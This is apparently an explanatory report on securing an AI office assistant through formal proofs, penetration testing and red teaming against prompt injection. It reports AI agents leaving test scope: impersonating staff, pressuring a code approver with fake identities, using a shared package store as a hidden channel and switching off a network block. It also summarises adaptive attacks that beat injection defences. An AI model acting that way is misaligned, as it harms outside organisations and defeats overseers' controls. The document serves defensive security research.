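Observation cannot refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. Suppose an expert says that a password needs at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting this would take a shorter password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password was secure. By contrast, a single break-in at a system that has a measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient.

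Security advice therefore tends to accumulate. A new attack can justify adding a measure, but no evidence can justify removing one or show which measures matter most. Herley cites a calculation that someone who follows the rule of using a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is comparable to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

Herley says explicitly that the argument does not affect proofs of sufficiency, so it does not make proofs pointless. It also does not show that every system is insecure. The asymmetry counts equally against the claim that no system can ever be secure, because no observation could refute that claim either.

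The argument also depends on claims that have no end date. The office assistant's claim covers twelve months, so it can turn out to be true. If another firm lost no records in the same year without egress control, it would refute the claim that egress control is necessary to avoid losing records for a year. But that firm would have to know that it had lost nothing. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome, which is doubtful for stolen data because the original stays where it was. A year without losses may also only mean that no capable attacker tried.

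Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. No test could refute "We need the mail gateway to be secure", but the firm can check in an afternoon whether the gateway stops the assistant from emailing a marked test record to an unapproved address, and whether the record gets out without it.

### The gap between formal model and machine

In a later paper, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and Paul van Oorschot separate what people can deduce from what they have to observe. For example, no measurement could contradict Pythagoras' theorem, but someone has to measure a real field to find out whether it is a right-angled triangle. Herley and van Oorschot conclude that a proof can't guarantee anything about the world, including how well the proof's axioms fit it.

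Böhme lists nine difficulties with making reliable statements about security. Several arise between layers of a system. A specification can be sound while the code that implements it is faulty. The most widely used implementation of the hash function SHA-3, for example, contained a memory error that let attackers run their own code. Correct code can be compiled into unsafe instructions, and correct instructions can leak secrets through the processor. Other difficulties concern the security properties themselves. In 2018 Google introduced an Android tool for cropping images that only marked the cropped part and left its data in the file. Researchers reported this in 2023. Before then, probably nobody had listed the deletion of cropped data as a security property.

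Böhme concludes that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He proposes improving security by counterexample. After verifying a system, its developers invite attacks on the actual system. When one succeeds, they work out which assumption, property or part of the formal model allowed the attack, correct both that and the software, and verify the system again. The seL4 researchers have responded to Spectre in much the same way.

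This is good practice but weaker as a theory than it appears. By Herley's reasoning, no observation could refute the statement that every large system has an exploitable flaw, and the qualifier "sufficiently large" makes it even harder to test. Böhme's evidence is a collection of failures, which can't show that failure is universal. He also describes seL4 and CompCert as among the most secure systems ever. His procedure ends when attackers stop finding counterexamples, which depends on how hard they look.

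The part of his argument that survives is the distinction between conditional and absolute guarantees. A proof establishes that a property holds if certain assumptions hold, but it can't establish those assumptions. seL4's developers point out that a complete list of assumptions still makes it much easier to decide whether to trust the kernel, because people can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Attackers can read the list too, but under Kerckhoffs's principle the defender should already expect that.

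### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that neither training nor testing can reliably control an AI system more capable than the people who built it. Even such a system can't do what is mathematically impossible, so they want powerful AI to run only on hardware and software that require proof. For example, a chip might run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's rules. An untrusted AI could find the proof, because checking a proof is easy and doesn't require trusting whoever found it. They also hope that researchers can extract what an AI model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify.

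*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a family of approaches to guaranteeing AI safety, each with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

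The specification and the world model have drawn most of the criticism. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. A team can substitute a narrower rule that a computer can check, but a capable system might satisfy that rule while doing damage it doesn't cover. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), concentrates on the world model, arguing that strong guarantees about the physical world would require far more accurate models and measurements than anyone has, and that AI is unlikely to supply them soon.

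Supporters reply that the specification need not cover every harm, because a useful one can be narrow and cautious. The world model can include several competing hypotheses and lean towards overestimating danger. A monitor can also compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to a simpler, safer system if they don't match.

These replies help, but a short calculation shows how far. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and let δ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

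P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred (both invented figures), the limit is about one in a hundred. Improving the proof so that ε is one in a billion would barely change the limit. Lowering it substantially requires reducing δ, which a proof cannot do alone because δ concerns how well the mathematics matches the world.

How small δ can be depends on what the world model has to describe. It could be very small for a program that compares an address with a list, but nobody knows how to estimate it for an AI system that gives medical advice to a million people. The case for guaranteed safety is therefore strongest where the AI system's surroundings are software.

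### Cheaper proofs and formal rules for sandboxes

The objection that proofs take too much work has become weaker. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, again including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. The success rates were 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, where the writer typically has to supply more of the proof. Most of the tasks were small programs, far smaller than an operating system kernel, but models have improved considerably since then.

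If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will spend more time checking whether the theorem is the right one. Böhme reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures. He also cites a study in which people often made mistakes when translating English statements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof could make all three consistent but useless. For example, a mail gateway that never sends anything satisfies S ⊆ A, and so does one whose approved list contains every address.

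Researchers have also begun to write formal rules for the sandboxes around agents. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, assume that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and will sooner or later turn malicious. They describe the files, processes and network connections that an agent might use, and which permissions it has for each. Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. If it reads a sensitive file f, for instance, it loses the ability to send data out for good:

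read(f) ⇒ □ ¬send,

where □ means "at every later moment" and ¬ means "not". The office assistant could browse the web freely until it opened a customer record. A fixed rule would have to ban either the browsing or the records from the start.

An automatic solver checks whether a developer's settings obey the rules. ClawLess then translates the rules into limits on system calls, the requests any program makes to read files or use the network. A monitor outside the agent enforces these limits.

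The formal part of ClawLess covers the rules and settings but not the software that enforces them. Lu and colleagues assume that this software and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no such software or hardware exists. They also exclude attacks like Spectre. They build the monitor on gVisor partly because it has had one published vulnerability in ten years, compared with 37 for Docker's ordinary containers. The difference may reflect attention as much as quality, since Böhme notes that people find more flaws in software that more people have a reason to attack. The paper reports no experiments, so it is better evidence that designers can state useful rules precisely than that a sandbox can enforce them.

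### Proofs about the AI model itself

Everything proved so far about agents concerns their surroundings, but researchers have also proved properties of small AI models themselves. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, how a network would rate its options whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a short list.

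Current language models are many millions of times larger than the collision-avoidance networks, but the lack of a precise specification may be a bigger obstacle than size. The collision-avoidance networks take a few numbers as input, and engineers can state the correct behaviour in terms of those numbers. Nobody has stated as precisely what it means for a language model to ignore a stranger's instructions, because ordinary work requires it to act on some of what strangers write. Without that statement, there is no theorem to prove, even with better tools.

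The office assistant's firm can therefore expect proof to help with some of the statements it would like to make but not others.

| Statement | Could the firm prove it? | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway sends mail only to addresses on the approved list | Yes, for the gateway's own code | Whether the list is right, and every route other than email |
| Programs in the half that handles records cannot read or write the other half's memory | Yes, on a kernel such as seL4 in a verified configuration | Timing channels and faulty hardware |
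| The assistant cannot send data out after it opens a record | Yes, for the rule; proving the software that enforces it would take far more work | Data it saved for a later session, unless the rule covers memory |
| An email to a customer contains only that customer's data | Only if software outside the AI model selects the data | Anything the AI model adds in its own words |
| The AI model ignores injected instructions | No | There is no formal statement to begin with |

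With the first three proofs, the firm could claim that nothing the AI model outputs can send a customer record to an unapproved destination, provided that the approved list is correct, the hardware behaves as the formal model describes, and customer records can leave only through the gateway. The gateway condition is the most likely to be false, and the firm can test it by paying someone to look for another way out.

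## Penetration testing the deployed system

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, to find its weaknesses. Testers work on the running system, so they can find a way out that the firm left off its diagram or excluded from its formal model. However, their attacks are real and can do damage. When AI agents carry out the test, they may also attack systems that nobody meant to include.

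### From written permission to retest

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides penetration testing into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), two of its authors, describe it as an overview of key elements rather than a complete testing programme. Most of the procedure applies unchanged to today's AI agents, although the guide is much older than they are.

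During planning, before any testing starts, management has to authorise the test in writing, because the testers will do things that the firm's policies forbid and that the law may forbid too. This document, called the rules of engagement, lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the firm can't risk interrupting. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing as well. NIST also tells testers to check that the public IP addresses on the list belong to the firm.

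The rules of engagement should cover emergencies too. Testers sometimes find traces of a real intruder, and both sides need to know beforehand whether the test stops and who can restart it. NIST recommends involving lawyers in every penetration test. The lawyers can use the contract to settle who pays for damage and how testers must handle any personal data they see.

Testers start the discovery phase by gathering public information, such as staff names on the firm's website. They then scan the network to see which machines respond and what software they run, and compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners are much faster than people at this, but they miss new or obscure weaknesses and raise many false alarms.

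In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit each suspected weakness. A successful exploit proves that the weakness exists, which a scan can't do. It may at first give them only limited access, such as an ordinary employee's account on one machine, so they look around again from there and try to get further. This lets them find weaknesses that are serious only in combination. At the office assistant's firm, a tester might guess a staff password, notice that the account can read the log store, and find copies of customer records there. If the testers had listed the weak password and the log access as separate findings, they would probably have rated both as minor.

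Throughout the other phases, testers keep logs and update administrators. They finish with a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and recommends a repair. Someone then has to test the repairs, preferably not the person who made them. The retest should include the original attack and a search for ways round each repair, since OpenAI's agents got out through a different flaw within days of the repair to the company's package service.

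### Choices that change the result

The firm can give the testers only a list of network addresses, or it can give them an employee's account and the design documents. Starting with only the addresses shows how much an outsider could learn, but it uses up paid time. If a ten-day test costs $20,000 (an invented price) and the testers spend four days working out the design, the firm has paid $8,000 for information it already had. The security claim about the office assistant should hold against an attacker who knows the design, so the firm should hand over the documents. A firm that wants both kinds of test usually runs the outsider's version first.

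The firm also has to decide whether to warn its own defenders. An unannounced test shows whether they detect an attack and how they respond. An announced test is safer, because administrators can tell the testers' traffic from a real attack and call the testers if something breaks. The few managers who know about an unannounced test have to follow any alarm as it moves up the organisation and step in before somebody reports a breach to an outside body.

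Most firms buy a fixed number of days of testing, which makes the cost predictable. The alternative is to set a fixed goal, such as extracting one customer record. A goal keeps the testers focused on the claim being tested, whereas testers with only a time limit may fill their report with easy findings that have little to do with it. But if the testers stop at their first success, the firm learns nothing about the second-easiest route, and if they never succeed, the test has no natural end. The firm can set both a goal and a time limit, and have the testers use any remaining time to look for other routes.

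Testers can attack the live system or a copy. NIST suggests considering a copy with false data if the test could expose personal information or interrupt the service, but warns that copies usually differ from the original in ways that hide vulnerabilities. For the office assistant, the main danger of a live test is exposing customer records. The firm could plant false records in the live database and let the testers take only those.

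### Threat-led tests of financial firms

Large European financial firms probably undergo the most demanding regular penetration tests of any companies. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required firms selected by the authorities to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although an authority can change the interval. The tests target the live systems behind a firm's critical functions. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and has since aligned with DORA, sets out how to run them.

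A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the defenders. An outside company studies which attackers are likely to target the firm and how they work, and the testers turn its findings into scenarios, which they spend at least twelve weeks acting out. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that one good defence doesn't take up all the testing time. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm draws up a repair plan.

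Twelve weeks of skilled work would cost far more than the office assistant's firm could justify, but the leg-up is cheap and suits AI agents well. The firm can let the testers send tool requests directly, as if a malicious email had already taken over the model. The testers can then concentrate on the mail gateway, the proxy and the database limits, and leave the wording of emails to red teaming. This arrangement also reproduces the worst case that David C advises developers to plan for.

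### A scope for the office assistant

The scope of a conventional penetration test is a list of machines. For the office assistant, the list might include the mail server, the customer database and the machine that runs the assistant. A tester who kept to that list could miss most of the routes by which a record might leave.

| Left out | Why it matters to the claim | What the testers need permission to do |
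|---|---|---|
| Tools | They act in the firm's name on systems that aren't on the list | Trigger each tool through text that the assistant reads, and also directly |
| Memory | Text that arrives on one day can affect a task a week later | Leave text in memory, wait, and remove it afterwards |
| Package proxy | It contacts outside systems on the assistant's behalf | Try to send marked data through it |
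| Delegated credentials | Other systems give the assistant the access of whoever lent it the credential | Use the credentials wherever the assistant could |

Memory is the easiest of these to neglect, because a ten-day test leaves little time for delayed effects to appear. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an exploratory study, researchers attacked agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and file access in a live laboratory. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Testers should therefore check the mail gateway's records and their own receiving server rather than rely on the assistant's account of what it did.

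The sample scope below uses invented details throughout.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Authority | The head of security authorises this test for ten working days. The hosting and email providers have consented in writing. |
| Goal | Get marked customer records to the testers' own server, which is not on the approved list, by as many different routes as possible. |
| In scope | The assistant's software, tools, memory and credentials; the customer database; the mail gateway; the package proxy; the login service; the log store; the name server. |
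| Out of scope | Every other system, including customers' and suppliers' mailboxes, public websites and the public package registry. The testers' own servers are the only exception. |
| Test data | 200 false customer records, each with its own mark. Testers may not copy real ones. |
| Starting position | Days 1 to 3: email and test web pages only. From day 4: direct control of the assistant's tool requests. |
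| Packages | Testers publish only to a private stand-in for the public registry. |
| Who knows | Three managers, one of whom is always on call. |

The testers need a private registry because strangers could install anything they published on the real one. They can also use the 200 false records to check the database's daily limit of 300. Taking all 200 on top of a normal day's 200 would bring the total to 400, which should trigger the limit.

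The stopping rule could read as follows. The testers stop immediately if a real record leaves the firm, if their traffic reaches a system outside the scope, if they find signs of a real intruder, or if staff can't use the assistant for more than ten minutes. Either side can stop the test by telephone without giving a reason, and only the head of security can restart it, in writing. If the testers get a marked record out, they note the route, tell the firm the same day, and continue the test by looking for another route.

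### How much testers find

The best recent evidence comes from a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack the network for about ten hours, starting with an ordinary student's access. They also gave several AI agents the same task. The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had deadlines for repairing them.

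The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, and each professional found at least one that gave control of a system. The most any one of them found was 13, about 27% of the total, and the average was just under 7, or 14%. Most of them found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. A firm that hired just one of these testers would have received a worrying report but missed at least 36 of the 49.

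The professionals' active working hours did not correlate with their success. Some started a scan and came back later for the results, while others investigated by hand as the scan ran. The weaker ones relied on automated tools without checking the output. Two testers from different companies, each testing the office assistant for a week, would probably find more than one tester working for two weeks, although ten people on one network are too few to confirm this. The ten also had less time than usual, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks.

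An older comparison suggests that different methods overlap as little as different people do in the vulnerabilities they find. In *One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams applied four techniques to two electronic health record systems: exploratory manual testing, systematic manual testing, automated penetration testing, and automated source code analysis. Almost no vulnerability turned up with more than one technique. Systematic manual testing found the most design flaws, code analysis found the most programming mistakes, and automated penetration testing found the most vulnerabilities per hour. The office assistant's weaknesses are probably mainly design flaws, such as a proxy that can reach too much, so automated penetration testing alone would be a poor choice despite its speed.

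A bug bounty, in which a company pays anyone who reports a valid vulnerability, brings in many more people. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied two of these programmes in 2013. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on its Chrome browser (roughly $1,160 each), and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox (roughly $3,000 each). The reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome's security advisories listed as fixed over that period, and 24% of Firefox's.

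Both programmes seemed good value compared with employing full-time researchers, but most of the repaired vulnerabilities came from other sources. Browsers suit bounties unusually well, because anyone can attack a copy on their own computer. A bounty on the office assistant would invite strangers to attack a live system that holds 50,000 real records. The firm could offer a bounty on a separate copy with false data, but that copy would lack the firm's actual login service and network.

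### AI agents as testers

Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one AI model supervises others and a separate component checks findings before submitting them. They gave each finding points for difficulty and severity, and ranked people and agents by their totals. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and would also have come second on severity alone.

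ARTEMIS had an advantage because it could follow several leads at once. When a scan showed something interesting, it started another agent to investigate, and at one point eight were running in parallel. One professional noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. ARTEMIS also got into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers failed to load its pages.

ARTEMIS did badly, however, with anything that needed a graphical interface, and it missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. Two of its 11 submissions were wrong, compared with two of the professionals' 71. When the researchers gave a second version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have had trouble noticing what was worth attacking. People and agents overlooked different things, so a firm that can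 afford both should probably use both.

Lin and colleagues give a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 submissions were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither version's cost includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout. If that person also cost $60 an hour, the $18 version would cost $78 an hour and the $59 version $119.

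The trial used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since completed entire attacks on AISI's hardened test network. An AI tester would probably do better today, and the gap in price has probably changed too. AISI's ranges do not measure false alarms, though, which take time to check. In the university trial, the IT staff knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how well agents find weaknesses, but provide little evidence about whether defenders would have caught the agents.

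### Tests that left their scope

None of the agents in the university trial left the agreed networks. Lin and colleagues had limited the scope to listed systems, which excluded the university's other systems and its cloud suppliers. A trained observer watched each session, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The observers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, none of which required the agent's cooperation.

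Other tests had weaker limits. In the summer of 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model's first attempts failed, and it then tried to get malware into a code repository on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve the change. Simulating the target did not confine the test, because the model could evidently still reach real people.

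Anthropic reviewed the incident and disclosed the results on 23 October. It found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, even when told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. A tester therefore can't rely on telling the agent to stop. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions of this kind, but a tester still needs a switch outside the model that can stop the test.

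A test can also reach real organisations without attacking anything. In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The form was live, although the pages seem to have been meant as practice material. According to the Associated Press, the tip went to spam and never reached the police. Anthropic said it was changing the model's training in response.

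The clearest example of scope rules failing one after another comes from October 2026. Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether agents would take unauthorised actions when they faced an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this.

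TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' passwords and private records of the benchmark. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours the decoy received 36,411 requests and the staff received 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

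| Limit on the test | What it wrongly assumed |
|---|---|
| None on the live website (20 October) | Agents looking for answers would not attack whoever holds them |
| A local copy, with the site's name redirected to it (23 October) | Agents would not recognise the copy, and could reach the real site only by name |
| A block on the addresses that the agents had used | The site had no other usable address |
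| A proxy that prevented direct connections | No outside service would fetch the site's pages for the agents |
| Separate agents with a shared store of software packages | Agents could not use the store to exchange messages |

The first assumption is inferred from the set-up, but TecnoAndroid describes failures of the other four. Two of those four relied on lists of what the agents could not do, which have to anticipate every alternative. The shared store repeated a mistake from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents also used what Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the attack, calls an unsanctioned message board.

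Epoch AI agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent Epoch AI's decoy more than 65,000 further requests. In tests with no network connection, agents tried to switch off a mock control that blocked the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Trajectory Labs admitted shortcomings in its procedures, including tests run without consent. It suspended all its safety testing on 2 November, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports.

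These agents had an impossible goal and constant encouragement, so their behaviour doesn't show how often an office assistant would do the same. It is more relevant to AI penetration testers, which also have a difficult goal and instructions to persist. NIST had long advised testers to get written consent from the owners of outside systems before a test, but Epoch AI gave its consent six days after the first attack.

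A victim also needs a way to identify a test. NIST recommends recording testers' IP addresses so that administrators can tell a test from an attack. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026, apparently without success. According to the Associated Press, Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September but could not say with confidence whose agents they were, or therefore whether they were part of a test.

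If the office assistant's testers want to use AI agents, the firm should add rules for them to the sample scope. A control that the agents can't alter should restrict their machines to the listed systems. Each agent needs its own package store. Someone with the power to cut the connection also has to watch the test as it runs, because Trajectory Labs' agents sent more than three requests a second to the decoy alone, and the company learned of it only from the transcripts. The firm could start with two or three agents, about as many as ARTEMIS usually ran at once, and allow more if the observers can keep up.

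## Red teaming the model and the agent

The penetration testers at the office assistant's firm could start from an already hijacked model and ignore the wording of emails. Red teaming measures how often an attacker manages to hijack the model in the first place. In red teaming of AI systems, people or programs play an adversary who tries to make the model, or the agent built around it, do something its owner forbids.

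### Testing behaviour instead of software

Penetration testers look for flaws in software, such as a proxy that forwards requests it should refuse. Such a flaw usually persists, and a programmer can repair it. Red teaming a model involves finding text that changes how it behaves. The same text can work once and then fail, because the model's output varies from run to run. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) took 62 attacks that had each succeeded once and repeated each one three times against the same model. Of the 186 repeats, 125 (67%) succeeded.

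One success shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works, and one failure shows very little. The useful result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Calculating it requires a judge, a person or program that decides which attempts succeeded. A penetration tester who has copied a customer record to their own server needs no judge, but people can disagree about whether a model's vague reply has revealed a secret.

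### A procedure for the office assistant

The firm first defines the forbidden outcome precisely enough for a program to recognise it. The firm could count every attempt by the model to email a marked false record to the testers' server, or only the records that arrive. The mail gateway should stop most attempts, so the two rates may differ greatly. The firm's claim depends on how often records arrive, but the number of attempts shows how heavily the firm relies on the gateway.

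The red team should match the attacker in the threat model. That attacker knows the design, so the testers need the assistant's instructions, the list of its tools and a description of every filter. The firm also fixes the number of attempts in advance and records all of them, because a team that can stop whenever it likes may stop after a lucky run.

Somebody then has to check the judge's verdicts against a sample of transcripts. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 5 real successes, and the judge wrongly counts 1 in 200 of the failures as successes. It will report about 10 successes, twice the true number. Errors of this size hardly matter when half of all attacks succeed, but they can outnumber the real successes when the success rate is very low.

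The report should give the success rate with a confidence interval. In a hypothetical test where 3 of 600 attempts succeed, the rate is 0.5%, and the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small counts, gives a 95% interval from 0.17% to 1.5%. Even if none of the 600 attempts succeeded, the true rate could still be above zero.

### Fixed tests, automated search and people

A fixed test set is a collection of previously gathered attack texts. It is cheap and repeatable, so it suits a firm that wants to check whether a software update made its assistant worse. Its weakness is that developers can train their models on known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial remedy for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get help that the developer forbids. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.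 Fixed sets can also become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

Automated search adapts to the system under test. A program proposes a text, scores the response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. It can run all night, but it optimises for the score rather than the real goal, and the model that writes the attacks may refuse some of them. Human experts can try attacks that such a model would refuse to write or never generate. They cost more, and they vary in skill as much as penetration testers do.

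### Twelve defences and the attackers who moved second

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The work later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

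Their attacks were adaptive, meaning that they designed or tuned each one for the defence it faced. They used four general approaches:

- Gradient methods use a model's internal workings to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to favour whatever has scored well. For each test case, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries.
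- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the best earlier attempts while another scores the results from 1 to 10.
- Human red teaming took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

| Type of defence | Result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for those two; up to 98% for RPO |
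| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Near zero for most defences, according to their developers | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% once the attacker knew its design |

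MELON's last two figures directly show that keeping the design secret gave little protection. This supports the assumption that attackers know the design.

The adaptive percentages mostly show the share of test cases that an attack eventually beat, however many tries it took. The contest also recorded how many individual submissions succeeded, and some defences look better by that measure. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% beat it with MELON. The defence made a single attempt far less likely to work, but contestants still found 69 successful injections against it across the models tested. The contest figures are noisy, though. In another challenge, submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash more often with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably more because of differences in who was attacking than because of the filter.

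Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the tests differed. An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. Its attacks bypassed all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

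All twelve defences in the later study depend on how a model reacts to text, so the results don't apply to a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Public competitions

Contests bring in far more attackers than a firm could hire. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the testing company Gray Swan ran one sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

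These counts give a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%, probably because it divides by user sessions instead of single attempts. The average was 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the chat and 27.1% for indirect injections, which arrive in outside material such as an email and are the kind the office assistant faces.

The organisers also tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models. One query was enough to make the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten queries were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

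A second contest focused on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, so attackers were not running out of ideas when the contest ended. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

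To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that roughly 2% of attempts caused the harmful action, about four times the headline success rate. The claim about the office assistant fails if a record leaks, whether or not an employee notices, so the firm should use the higher rate, which counts every harmful action.

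The contest also made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation before their text arrived and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues also found that attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore benefit from practising on a strong one.

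Programs may now be better at red teaming than most people. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 comparison, human contestants together beat every scenario in a selected subset, while automated search beat 69%. But OpenAI has since reported that its automated red teamer, GPT-Red, beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the indirect injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. That gap is very large, though OpenAI was testing its own tool, and the human contestants had less time to study GPT-5.1 because it joined the contest only in the second main wave.

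Gray Swan now repeats the contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack the agent software that companies use. This should fill an important gap, because the earlier contests used simulated tools or lightweight test environments.

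### Attackers that remember

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. They set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios, with each model serving as both attacker and defender. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see the results of its earlier attempts. The defending model started each round with no memory of the previous ones, as the office assistant might with each new email.

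Across 945 of these battles, attackers won in the first round 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the model. Within 15 rounds, they had won 7.9% of battles against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these rates were still rising. A company that tested only first attempts could have concluded that two of the three models were immune.

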